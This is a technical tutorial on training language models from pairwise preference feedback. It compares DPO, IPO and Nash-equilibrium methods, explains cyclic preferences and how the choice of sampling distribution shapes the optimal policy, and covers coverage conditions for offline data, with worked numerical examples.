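# Preference optimisation from pairwise feedback: training on fixed data and on data drawn from the current policy

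## Pairwise preferences, policies and the preference game

Preference optimisation is a family of methods for training a language model on pairwise comparisons of responses. A person or a second model reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, and training then makes answers like the chosen one more likely. This step comes after the model has learned to predict text and to imitate good answers. Comparisons are useful because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one or score each one.

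The standard approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a numerical score to the comparisons and then trains the model to produce high-scoring answers. A newer group of methods works from the comparisons directly. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) does so on a fixed dataset. Nash methods treat each comparison as a round in a game between two models and look for a model that no other model beats. If the compared answers come from the model being trained, IPO becomes a way for the model to play this game against itself. Most of the difficulties arise because every update then also changes the data.

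### Policies and preferences

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, in their tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*). For a given prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses, called the policy, π. The arguments below treat each prompt separately, so π(y) denotes the probability of response y, with the prompt left out.

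Training starts from a fixed model, the reference policy π_ref, which is usually a model that has already learned to imitate good answers. A penalty discourages the policy from moving far away from it. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts weight on responses that are rare under π_ref. If π_ref spreads its probability evenly over three responses and π always gives the same one, the divergence is log 3, about 1.1. The regularisation strength τ sets the weight of the penalty.

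The preference function p(y ≻ y') is the probability that the judge finds y better than y', for instance the chance that a randomly chosen person would prefer y. The probabilities p(y ≻ y') and p(y' ≻ y) sum to 1, so p(y ≻ y) = 1/2. Averaging over responses extends the notation to policies, so p(y ≻ π') is the win rate of response y against responses from π', and p(π ≻ π') is the win rate of policy π against policy π'. The compared responses are drawn from the sampling distribution μ, which may be the reference policy, the current policy or another distribution.

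### One score per response

The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, gives every response a single score r(y) and makes the preference depend only on the difference between two scores:

p(y ≻ y') = σ( r(y) − r(y') ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Elo ratings in chess rest on the same idea. A lead of log 9, about 2.2, means winning nine times in ten. RLHF estimates r from comparisons and then looks for the policy with the highest average score minus τ KL(π ‖ π_ref). That problem has an exact solution:

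π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( r(y) / τ )

The sign ∝ means "equal up to a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1".

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) turns this solution around. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved it for the score, which gives r(y) = τ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant that is the same for every response. Bradley–Terry uses only differences, so the constant drops out and the policy itself can stand in for the score. With y⁺ for the winner of a pair, y⁻ for the loser and E for the average over the dataset, the loss is

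L_DPO(π) = −E[ log σ( τ log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − τ log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)) ) ]

Each DPO training step raises the probability of winners relative to losers, with more weight on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. The method needs no separate score model or reinforcement learning, but it still assumes that a score exists.

### Why a population can go round in circles

Majority preferences can form a cycle even when each voter's preferences are consistent, which social choice theorists call the Condorcet paradox. Suppose three voters rank three responses from best to worst. The first ranks them y₁, y₂, y₃, the second y₂, y₃, y₁, and the third y₃, y₁, y₂. Then the first and third voters prefer y₁ to y₂, the first and second prefer y₂ to y₃, and the second and third prefer y₃ to y₁, so each preference has a majority of 2/3.

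No score can reproduce a cycle in which y₁ is preferred to y₂, y₂ to y₃, and y₃ to y₁, because r(y₁) > r(y₂) > r(y₃) > r(y₁) is impossible. This limitation extends beyond the Bradley–Terry formula. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) requires only that the majority's choice in each pair get the higher score, and proves that, barring ties, such a score exists exactly when the preferences contain no cycle.

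It is less clear how often this matters in practice. Liu and colleagues also proved that if at least three labellers rank n responses at random, under a fairly broad model of randomness, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. But real rankings share a good deal of structure, and the theorem holds even if the only cycle among thousands of responses involves ones that nobody would choose. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats all of them, so a score could still pick out the fourth.

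Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, split the log-odds of a preference into a difference of scores and a purely cyclic remainder, and trained a judge with both parts. When built on the small model Gemma-2B-it, the judge improved on the baselines by a modest 1.23% on the benchmark RewardBench 2. Replacing the crowd with a single AI judge does not remove cycles either. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found them in one model's repeated choices and explained them as a mixture of several orderings, each consistent in itself. Cycles are therefore real, and the size of the risk in assuming they don't exist is unknown.

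### The game

When preferences form a cycle, there may be no response that beats all the others, so "the best response" is no longer a usable goal. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) studied this problem in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, where a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only which one wins, as when a search engine compares two rankings of documents. Their solution lets the learner randomise. A von Neumann winner is a probability distribution over options that wins at least half the time against every option. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists.

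Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace the idea back to voting theory in 1965. It also has a practical advantage over simpler rules, because language models often produce near-copies of the same response. Adding copies of an existing option can change which option has the most pairwise victories, as Dudík and colleagues point out, but it does not displace a von Neumann winner.

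Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, a paper that first circulated in 2023, brought this goal to language models and added the KL penalty. In the resulting regularised preference game, two players choose policies π and π'. The first tries to make the following quantity large and the second tries to make it small:

J(π, π') = p(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π' ‖ π_ref)

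The game rewards each player for winning comparisons and penalises it for moving away from the reference policy. Swapping the players turns J into 1 − J, so a policy playing against itself has J = 1/2.

Hold the opponent fixed, and the first player faces the RLHF problem again, with the win rate p(y ≻ π') in the place of the score. The best response is therefore π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ π')/τ), rescaled to sum to 1. A Nash equilibrium of this game is a policy that is a best response to itself. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, write the condition as

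π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp( p(y ≻ π*) / τ )

Munos and colleagues proved that there is exactly one such policy. Existence follows from the minimax theorem. The core of the uniqueness proof starts with two policies, π and ρ, that both satisfy the condition. Taking logarithms, subtracting one equation from the other, multiplying by π(y) − ρ(y) and summing over all responses gives τ[KL(π ‖ ρ) + KL(ρ ‖ π)] = p(π ≻ π) − p(π ≻ ρ) − p(ρ ≻ π) + p(ρ ≻ ρ) = 1/2 − 1 + 1/2 = 0. Both divergences must then be zero, so π and ρ are the same policy. The proof needs τ > 0, and without the penalty there can be several equilibria.

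At the equilibrium, J(π*, π) is at least 1/2 for every rival π. A rival can therefore win more than half of its comparisons against π* only if it diverges more from the reference policy than π* does, and its win rate can exceed one half by at most τ times the extra divergence.

Munos and colleagues give an example in which the equilibrium is more stable than the highest-scoring policy. Three groups of people, almost equal in size, have combined preferences that form a cycle. A tiny change in the size of one group switches the highest-scoring policy from always giving y₁ to always giving y₂, while the equilibrium still gives each response a probability near one third. They also show that the two targets can differ even when Bradley–Terry holds perfectly. Suppose the scores are 0, log 9 and log 2, and a constraint forces the policy to produce y₁ twice as often as y₂. The policy with the best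 average score then mixes y₁ and y₂, but it loses to one that always gives y₃, by 50 comparisons to 49. The mixture has the higher average because y₂ scores so highly, but a large lead in score still counts as only one win in a comparison.

The case is weaker for questions that have a correct answer, where nobody wants a model to choose at random among three replies. It is also weaker when one response beats all the others, because Liu and colleagues proved that the equilibrium then becomes that response as the penalty approaches zero.

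### A three-response example

A small game with three responses shows most of the behaviour that matters later. The responses form a cycle in which each beats the next with probability 0.9, a margin of a = 0.4 over an even chance. The reference policy assigns probability 1/3 to each response. Each entry in the preference matrix gives the probability that the row response beats the column response.

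| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| y₂ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| y₃ | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Against the uniform policy, every response has a win rate of (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.1)/3 = 0.5. The exponential in the equilibrium condition is then the same for all three responses, so the condition returns the uniform reference policy. The uniform policy is therefore the equilibrium for every τ > 0.

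Scores represent these preferences poorly. Munos and colleagues proved that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores reproduce each response's overall win rate against the sampling distribution. With uniform sampling, all three scores are equal, so the fitted model predicts an even split for pairs that actually split nine to one. The top-scoring response also depends on the sampling distribution, even when the judge's preferences stay the same. If half of the sampled responses are y₁ and the rest divide evenly between y₂ and y₃, the win rates of y₁, y₂ and y₃ are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6, and y₃ gets the top score. If half are y₂ instead, y₁ gets the top score.

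### Measuring the distance to equilibrium

The duality gap measures how much opponents could gain against a policy. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, define it as

DualGap(π) = max over π₁ of J(π₁, π) − min over π₂ of J(π, π₂)

The gap is never negative, and is zero only at the equilibrium. Because the game is symmetric, the gap equals twice the amount by which the best opponent's payoff exceeds 1/2. Some papers, including *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025), report half this quantity. In the example, ignoring the penalty, a policy that always gives y₁ loses to y₃ nine times in ten, so its gap is 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8.

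Suppose a learner repeatedly switches to the best response against its own previous policy, again without the penalty. It cycles forever from y₁ to y₃ to y₂ and back to y₁. Each of these policies has a gap of 0.8, but their average over a full cycle is uniform and has a gap of zero. The learner therefore achieves average-iterate convergence, in which only the average of all the policies approaches the equilibrium, but not last-iterate convergence, in which the final policy does.

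Most guarantees in classical game theory apply to the average of the policies produced during training. Swamy and colleagues showed that a single learner playing against itself has such a guarantee if its average regret (its shortfall against the best fixed choice in hindsight) shrinks towards zero. To use the average of a thousand language models, a developer would have to store all thousand and pick one at random for each response. Averaging the models' weights into a single model takes less storage, but only approximates the mixture. Last-iterate convergence is therefore a more useful guarantee for language models, and Munos and colleagues designed their algorithm, Nash-MD, to provide it.

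Less crude learners can also circle. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) simulated a variant of DPO on a cyclic preference matrix. When only a small share of samples came from the current policy, training settled down. As that share rose, the policy oscillated around the uniform policy in swings of increasing size.

### Where the pairs come from

Offline data are pairs that exist before training starts and do not change. In the usual DPO recipe, the reference policy generates two responses per prompt, people label them once, and training reuses the labelled pairs. This keeps labelling costs low and is repeatable, but the data contain no comparisons for responses the policy starts producing only during training.

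Online data come from the current policy at every training step, so the comparisons always concern responses the model now produces. This requires a judge that can compare new responses immediately and in unlimited numbers, which in practice usually means a trained preference model or a prompted language model rather than people. Munos and colleagues argue that such a judge remains accurate for longer than a score does as the policy changes. The judge compares both responses directly, so in the ideal case its output does not depend on which policy produced them, while a score fitted to comparisons with responses from earlier policies needs refitting. With limited data, even a preference model is less reliable on unfamiliar responses.

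Training in rounds falls between the two. In each round, the latest saved policy generates a large batch of pairs, the judge labels them, and training on them produces the next policy. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm works this way. The data stay fixed within a round, so each round is an ordinary offline problem, and humans can still do the labelling if there are few rounds.

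## Offline IPO: a squared loss against a fixed opponent

An offline dataset fixes the opponent in the preference game before training starts. That leaves a problem for one player, which IPO solves from labelled pairs. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, start from the following objective:

maximise over π: p(π ≻ μ) − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

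Azar and colleagues maximise the average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y')) minus the same penalty, where p(y ≻ y') is the preference probability and Ψ can be any non-decreasing function. If Ψ is the log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)), and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the best policy is the one that RLHF and DPO also aim for. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) is named after the function it uses instead, the identity Ψ(q) = q. Most of the differences between IPO and DPO follow from this choice.

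### The closed form

With μ fixed, the solution has the same exponential form as in RLHF, and a short calculation shows why. Let Z be the sum of π_ref(y) exp(p(y ≻ μ)/τ) over all responses, and define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( p(y ≻ μ) / τ ) / Z

Dividing the objective by τ and substituting log π* gives

Σ_y π(y) [ p(y ≻ μ)/τ − log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) ] = log Z − KL(π ‖ π*)

Z does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique best policy.

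Because μ is known in advance, the formula gives the policy directly. The equilibrium condition of the preference game looks almost identical, but the policy appears on both sides of it. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so under this formula training can change the odds between any two responses by a factor of at most e^(1/τ), which is about 148 for τ = 0.2.

### Why yes-or-no labels are enough

Nobody can apply this formula directly to a language model, because Z is a sum over every possible response and the win rates are unknown. Comparing two responses removes Z. Write u(y) = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) for the change in a response's log-probability. At the optimum, every pair satisfies

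u(y) − u(y') = ( p(y ≻ μ) − p(y' ≻ μ) ) / τ

One could therefore draw pairs from μ and minimise the average squared difference between the two sides. Azar and colleagues proved that this loss has a single minimum, at π*, when μ and π_ref give positive probability to exactly the same responses.

The win rates are still unknown, and estimating them would take many comparisons per response, so Azar and colleagues replace the difference in win rates with the label I, which is 1 if y beat y' and 0 otherwise. This seems wrong at first, because the average of I is p(y ≻ y'), which can be very different from the difference in win rates. In the three-response cycle with uniform sampling, for example, y₁ beats y₂ nine times in ten, but the difference in their win rates is zero.

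The substitution works because u(y) − u(y') separates into a part that depends only on y and a part that depends only on y'. Expanding the square in either version of the loss gives the same (u(y) − u(y'))² term, a cross term, and a term that does not involve π. Only the cross terms could affect the minimum differently. With labels, the relevant average is

E[ (u(y) − u(y')) I ] = E[ u(y) p(y ≻ μ) ] − E[ u(y') (1 − p(y' ≻ μ)) ] = E[ u(y) (2p(y ≻ μ) − 1) ]

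Averaging the label over opponents y' turns it into the win rate of y, and averaging it over y turns it into the loss rate of y'. With win rates in place of labels, the average is

E[ (u(y) − u(y')) (p(y ≻ μ) − p(y' ≻ μ)) ] = 2E[ u(y) p(y ≻ μ) ] − E[ u(y) ]

This is the same quantity. The last step holds because μ wins half of its comparisons against itself. A single label gives little information about a response's win rate, but the squared loss averages the results of comparing each response with many opponents from μ. The argument requires both responses to come independently from the same distribution, so it fails if, for example, one response in every pair comes from a stronger model.

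Each labelled pair can count twice, once in each order: the winner against the loser with I = 1, and the loser against the winner with I = 0. Adding the two squares and dropping a constant gives the IPO loss:

L_IPO(π) = E[ ( log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)) − 1/(2τ) )² ]

For τ = 0.2, the target 1/(2τ) is 2.5, so each label pulls the odds of winner to loser towards e^2.5 (about 12) times their value under the reference policy. If the odds rise above that level, the loss pulls them back down.

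Every label has the same target, whether the winner was clearly better or only slightly better. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises IPO for this, arguing that it strengthens the training signal for pairs with a small true difference and weakens it for pairs with a large one. The criticism is fair for a pair with a single label, but repeated labels soften the effect. If there are only two responses and 80% of people prefer y₁, four labels in five pull towards +2.5 and the fifth pulls towards −2.5, so the loss is lowest at 1.5. A language model can average over similar pairs in much the same way, though how well it does so depends on the model.

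### Why DPO can ignore the reference policy

DPO uses the same log-ratio difference but a different loss. For a single pair in which a share q of the labels favours y₁, the DPO loss is lowest when τ times the log-ratio difference equals log(q/(1 − q)). The IPO loss is lowest when that product equals q − 1/2.

| Share of labels for y₁ | DPO: τ × log-ratio difference | IPO: τ × log-ratio difference |
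|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.49 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.50 |
| 1 | infinite | 0.50 |

The same τ restrains the policy less in DPO than in IPO. Near an even split, DPO moves the policy about four times as far, which a developer could correct by choosing a larger τ. But when the labels are unanimous, the DPO optimum gives y₂ zero probability for any finite τ. The log-odds also give small improvements near 100% a large weight, so raising a preference probability from 99% to about 99.3% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 60%.

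Labels are often unanimous even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer one of two responses, three labels will all agree 52% of the time, and a single label is always unanimous. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) stresses that one person's choice is a poor estimate of a population's preference and should not count as evidence of unanimity. Many public datasets nevertheless contain only one label per pair. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) shows that with one label per pair, the minimum of the DPO loss does not depend on the reference policy, whatever the value of τ. The IPO minimum still moves towards the reference policy as τ grows.

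Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF suffers less from this problem because its separate score model underfits the preference data. Fitting unanimous labels exactly would require infinite scores, which the model never reaches in practice, partly because developers regularise it. This underfitting keeps the final policy closer to the reference policy. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate score model.

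These results describe the minimum of the loss, but real training often stops far from it. Chen and colleagues found that Zephyr-7B-DPO gave the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one for 54% of pairs, after adjusting for length. Perfect optimisation would have given a median of 98% over a range of regularisation strengths. Hu and colleagues also argue that early stopping and other limits on training can keep DPO models near their reference policy. DPO's lack of regularisation is therefore a weakness of the loss, but its practical effect depends on how long and how hard a developer trains.

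The finite target can also leave the worse response more likely than the better one. If the reference policy makes the worse response 100 times as likely, multiplying the odds in favour of the better response by 12 still leaves the worse one about eight times as likely. The policy has then reached IPO's target, but a user will mostly see the worse response.

### Experiments with two, three and four responses

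Azar and colleagues tested these predictions on bandit problems, where a policy chooses among a few options without a prompt. Their simplest case has two responses, a uniform reference policy and a judge who always prefers y₁. DPO gives y₁ probability 1 for every τ. Under uniform sampling, y₁ has a win rate of 3/4 and y₂ has a win rate of 1/4, so IPO gives y₁ probability σ(1/(2τ)), which is 0.62 for τ = 1 and 0.99 for τ = 0.1.

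The experiments used policies that choose among three responses, trained on sampled comparisons for 18,000 gradient steps with ten random seeds. In one dataset, each pair appears once and the labels form a consistent ranking. DPO converged to always giving the top response, however strong the regularisation, while IPO kept substantial probability on all three responses when τ was large. With a uniform reference policy, the policy that minimises the IPO loss on this dataset gives the three responses probabilities of about 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23 for τ = 1, and gives the top response 0.96 for τ = 0.1.

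Another test included a response that never won a comparison. DPO drove its probability to zero for every τ, while IPO reduced it gradually as the regularisation weakened. Azar and colleagues consider responses with no wins the more common problem in real data. A language model can produce so many responses that most appear in the data once or never, and a response that appears once has an even chance of losing its only comparison.

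The last test is harder to interpret. One response, y₄, beats each of three others with probability 0.75, and those three form a cycle in which y₁ beats y₂ with probability 0.99. With τ = 0.1, IPO favoured y₄ and DPO favoured y₁. Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's result to the 0.99 preference, but that cannot be the full explanation. Under uniform sampling, y₄ wins 69% of its comparisons and y₁ wins 50%. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores follow the order of these win rates, so a fully trained DPO policy should also favour y₄. DPO's preference for y₁ may come from the sample of pairs or from incomplete training.

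These experiments confirm that the two losses behave as the mathematics predicts, but none involved a language model, so they cannot show which loss produces better answers. Hu and colleagues repeated the three-response test with a very small τ of 0.00001 and found that the policy trained with IPO also put all its probability on one response. IPO therefore makes τ effective, but a developer still has to choose a sensible value.

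Hu and colleagues also proved a limitation that the two methods share. Suppose the reference policy is already ideal for some prompts and poor for others. Under mild conditions on the labels, any training with DPO, IPO or a similar loss that improves the policy where it was poor must make it worse where it was ideal. On almost any data, some movement away from the reference policy lowers either loss, and the same τ applies to every prompt. How serious this is depends on the meaning of "ideal". In their experiments, the ideal policy gives each response a probability in proportion to how strongly people prefer it, whereas IPO trains the policy to win comparisons against μ.

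### The data source is also the opponent

In IPO, the model that generated the dataset's pairs, μ, is also the opponent that the policy is trained to beat. Calandriello and colleagues point out that fixing one player in the regularised preference game at μ gives the other player exactly the IPO objective, so offline IPO finds a best response to μ.

In the usual recipe, the reference policy generates the data, so μ = π_ref. Keeping that policy unchanged would give a win rate of 1/2 and no penalty, so the optimal policy π* must win at least 1/2 + τ KL(π* ‖ π_ref) of its comparisons with π_ref. There is no such guarantee when the data come from a much stronger model, because a policy kept close to a weak reference may still lose to that model.

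The three-response cycle shows how much the choice of opponent matters. Every row of the table below uses the same preferences, uniform reference policy and τ = 0.2, and only μ changes.

| Sampling distribution μ | Win rates of y₁, y₂, y₃ against μ | IPO policy |
|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) |
| (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.58, 0.30, 0.62 | (0.41, 0.10, 0.49) |
| (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | 0.38, 0.70, 0.42 | (0.14, 0.69, 0.17) |

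When y₁ makes up 60% of the data, y₃ does best because it usually beats y₁, and y₁ does well because it usually beats y₂, which makes up another 30%. The resulting policy wins 57% of its comparisons against μ. But a policy that always gives y₃ would beat the resulting policy 62% of the time, whereas no policy can beat the uniform one more than half the time. Training against a fixed opponent can thus produce a policy that a different opponent easily beats.

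Collecting more labels from the same μ does not help, since the table was already calculated as if the preferences were known perfectly. DPO's optimum can also depend on μ. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that the DPO optimum is the same for every μ that covers all responses if and only if the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. IPO's optimum can depend on μ even then, because win rates depend on the opponent.

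### When the best response does not come first

We would naturally want any method to give the highest probability to a response that beats every other one, which voting theorists call a Condorcet winner. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* examines when IPO does this. Its theorems assume that the preferences are known exactly, that responses are drawn independently from μ and, for most results, that μ gives every response positive probability. They also assume a uniform reference policy. With any other reference policy, the results apply to how much each response gains relative to π_ref.

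For every fixed μ, there are preferences under which IPO does not rank the Condorcet winner first. The paper gives an example with three responses and uniform sampling, in which y₁ beats both y₂ and y₃ with probability 0.58, while y₂ beats y₃ with probability 0.92. The average win rates against the sampled responses are 0.56 for y₁ and 0.61 for y₂. With τ = 0.2, IPO gives y₂ a probability of 0.50 and y₁ only 0.38, although most people prefer y₁ to y₂.

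This happens because IPO ranks responses by their average win rate, which under uniform sampling gives the same order as the Borda score from voting theory. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) describes the same conflict, in which one option narrowly beats every other, but a second has a higher average because it loses narrowly to the first and beats the rest by wide margins. IPO is not obviously wrong in such cases, since a response that nearly everyone prefers to the common alternatives may be a sensible choice. But if the aim is to find the response that no other response beats, IPO can miss it.

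A sampling distribution that suits the preferences fixes this failure. Suppose almost all samples are the Condorcet winner. Its win rate is then close to 1/2, because it is mostly compared with itself, and every other response has a lower win rate, because it is mostly compared with the winner and usually loses. Adding a small share of uniform sampling preserves this order and ensures that every response appears. Less extreme distributions can also work. In the example above, IPO ranks y₁ first whenever y₃ makes up less than a fifth of the samples.

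The same idea works when there is no Condorcet winner. The Smith set is the smallest set of responses whose members all beat every response outside it. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves that, for any preferences, some μ makes IPO give every member of the Smith set a higher probability than any response outside it. The proof chooses a μ that puts almost all its probability on the Smith set, in proportions that let every member win at least half the time against responses drawn from the set. Responses outside the set lose to every member, so their win rates stay below one half.

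But choosing such a μ requires knowing which responses are good before collecting the data. The paper argues that people and well-trained models already produce good responses more often than a uniform sampler would, so using their responses brings μ closer to the desired one. It leaves for future work a method that learns μ from comparisons.

### Orders that no sampling can recover

Getting the whole ranking right is harder than getting the top response right. Preferences are transitive if the responses can be ordered so that each wins at least half the time against every later one. Even then, the best response can end up almost anywhere when responses are ranked by win rate against the fixed opponent. Suppose there are ten responses, and the best beats each of the others slightly more than half the time, while each of the others almost always beats those below it. If nearly all the opponent's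 samples are the last response, the eight in between have win rates near 1, and the best response ranks ninth with a win rate just above 1/2.

For some transitive preferences, no μ with full support gives the correct order. The four responses below are an example. Each entry is the probability that the row response beats the column response, and the correct order is y₁, y₂, y₃, y₄.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
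|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| y₂ | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| y₃ | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| y₄ | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

The top two rows show that y₁ does 0.1 better than y₂ when the opponent is y₁ or y₂, but 0.2 worse when it is y₃ or y₄. So y₁ ranks above y₂ only if at least two thirds of the samples are y₁ or y₂. The bottom two rows have the opposite pattern, so y₃ ranks above y₄ only if at least two thirds of the samples are y₃ or y₄, which cannot be true at the same time as the first condition.

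Such conflicts disappear under the stronger assumption that preferences are strongly transitive. This means that, for any three responses ranked from best to worst, the first beats the third at least as often as it beats the second, and at least as often as the second beats the third. A higher-ranked response then does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent, so its average win rate is at least as high for any μ, and IPO never reverses their order. Bradley–Terry preferences are strongly transitive, but those in the table above are not, because y₁ beats y₄ less often than it beats y₂.

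IPO also never lowers the odds of y relative to y' when people come to prefer y to y' more strongly and nothing else changes. This holds for all preferences and every μ.

### Better samples make the policy sharper

When preferences are strongly transitive, μ does not reverse the ranking but still affects how strongly the policy favours the top responses. For example, if three responses follow the Bradley–Terry model, and y₁ beats y₂ with probability 0.75 and y₂ beats y₃ with probability 0.99, then y₁ beats y₃ with probability 0.997. The two better responses have nearly the same win rate against y₃, so comparisons with y₃ give little information about which of them is better.

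With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.2, uniform sampling makes y₁ 2.3 times as likely as y₂. If the sampling distribution μ shifts towards the better responses, to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), the ratio rises to 3.1. If 90% of the samples are y₃ and the rest are split evenly between y₁ and y₂, the ratio falls to 1.2.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves a general version of this effect for strongly transitive preferences. It compares two sampling distributions, one of which leans further towards the top of the ranking, meaning that the probability it adds is largest for the best response and never increases further down. The odds between two responses are more extreme under the distribution that leans towards the top if, for every m, the better response's average advantage against the top m opponents is at least as large as its average advantage against all opponents.

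The paper shows that this condition holds under Bradley–Terry preferences when a few good responses score far above a long tail of poor ones and there is a minimum gap in score between any two good responses. With ten good responses out of a thousand and a gap of 6 down to the tail, a minimum gap of 0.1 between good responses is enough, which corresponds to the better one winning 52.5% of comparisons. The situation is probably often similar for language models, since most possible strings of text are bad answers to any given prompt.

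The extra sharpness is useful when the task requires separating a correct answer from a nearly correct one, but it also reduces variety among answers of similar quality. The sharpening can compound when the trained policy generates the next round of data.

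## What a fixed dataset can and cannot determine

Offline IPO finds a policy that does well against μ, the distribution behind the dataset. The Nash equilibrium is harder to find because it must not lose on average to any policy, including policies whose responses never appear in the data. Knowing the preference function for every pair of responses would be enough to compute the equilibrium. A dataset has labels for only some pairs, so whether it determines the equilibrium depends on which pairs it includes.

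### Covering the equilibrium is not enough

When every response has a score, a pessimistic learner needs data on only the best policy's responses, a condition called single-policy coverage. A pessimistic learner assumes a low score for any response it has little data on. Because the data give a reliable estimate for the best policy, the learner chooses a different policy only if its cautious estimate for that policy is at least as high.

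In a game, the value of a policy also depends on the opponent, which may use responses that are missing from the data. Suppose two populations of judges have the following preferences over three responses. Each entry is the probability that the first response in the row wins.

| Comparison | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ against y₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| y₁ against y₃ | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| y₂ against y₃ | 0.1 | 0.6 |

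Without the KL penalty, always giving y₁ is an equilibrium for population A, since no response beats it, and always giving y₂ is an equilibrium for population B. Suppose μ produces y₁ and y₂ equally often and never produces y₃. Each population's dataset covers its equilibrium, but in both datasets the labels split evenly between y₁ and y₂, so no number of labels can distinguish the two populations.

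The learner cannot avoid the problem by hedging. An equal mixture of y₁ and y₂ loses to y₃ 65% of the time in both populations. Even a learner who knew the whole table, but not which population it faced, could do no better than to choose y₃ 60% of the time and y₁ and y₂ 20% of the time each. Some response would still win 56% of its comparisons against that policy. By contrast, a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against μ is easy to find here, because any mixture of y₁ and y₂ does so.

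Zhang, Wang and colleagues proved in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that single-policy coverage is insufficient in games with several players, extending an earlier result for games with observed rewards. In their setting, each player's comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, so the failure does not depend on cyclic preferences.

### Comparisons with every rival

The missing information is how rivals fare against the equilibrium policy. Unilateral coverage requires the data to include the comparisons that arise when one player follows π* and the other plays anything at all. If μ₂(y, y') is the frequency with which the dataset compares y with y', one version of the condition asks for a finite constant C such that, for every policy π and every pair of responses,

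π*(y) π(y') ≤ C μ₂(y, y')

In the example, population A's dataset would need comparisons of y₁ with y₃. These would show that y₃ wins only 40% of the time, which is enough to establish that nothing beats y₁. The dataset would not need comparisons of y₂ with y₃.

Uniform coverage requires data on every pair of policies, which is much more demanding than unilateral coverage. With 1,000 responses and an equilibrium that always gives the same one, unilateral coverage requires 999 comparisons and uniform coverage requires 499,500. It is hard to collect only those 999 deliberately, because a developer would have to know the equilibrium to choose them. If both responses are drawn independently from μ, as is usual, then μ must produce every response that a rival policy might use.

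*Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proves that unilateral coverage is sufficient, and Cui and Du showed in 2022 that it is necessary in the worst case for offline two-player games. In the first paper's experiments in simulated environments, including the cooking game Overcooked, adding trivial play to a dataset of expert demonstrations significantly improved the learned policies. This is consistent with the theory, since expert play alone rarely shows what happens when one player deviates, but the more varied data may also have made the scores easier to fit.

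### Planning for the worst case

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, applied pessimism to the regularised preference game. Their offline algorithm assumes that the true preference function is one of M candidates. It has three steps:

1. Find the candidate p̂ that gives the observed labels the highest likelihood.
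2. Keep every candidate whose squared differences from p̂, summed over the pairs in the dataset, are at most log(M/δ), where δ is the accepted probability of failure.
3. Choose the policy with the highest payoff when both the opponent and the remaining candidate are as unfavourable as possible.

If comparisons of y₁ and y₃ are added to the data for population A, the data determine every comparison involving y₁. Always giving y₁ then results in an even split at worst, while always giving y₂ could lose every comparison with y₃. The algorithm can therefore safely choose y₁.

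With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen policy's payoff against its best opponent falls short of 1/2 by at most

4 √( 2 log(M/δ) C / n )

where n is the number of labelled pairs. The duality gap is twice the shortfall. Halving the error takes four times as much data.

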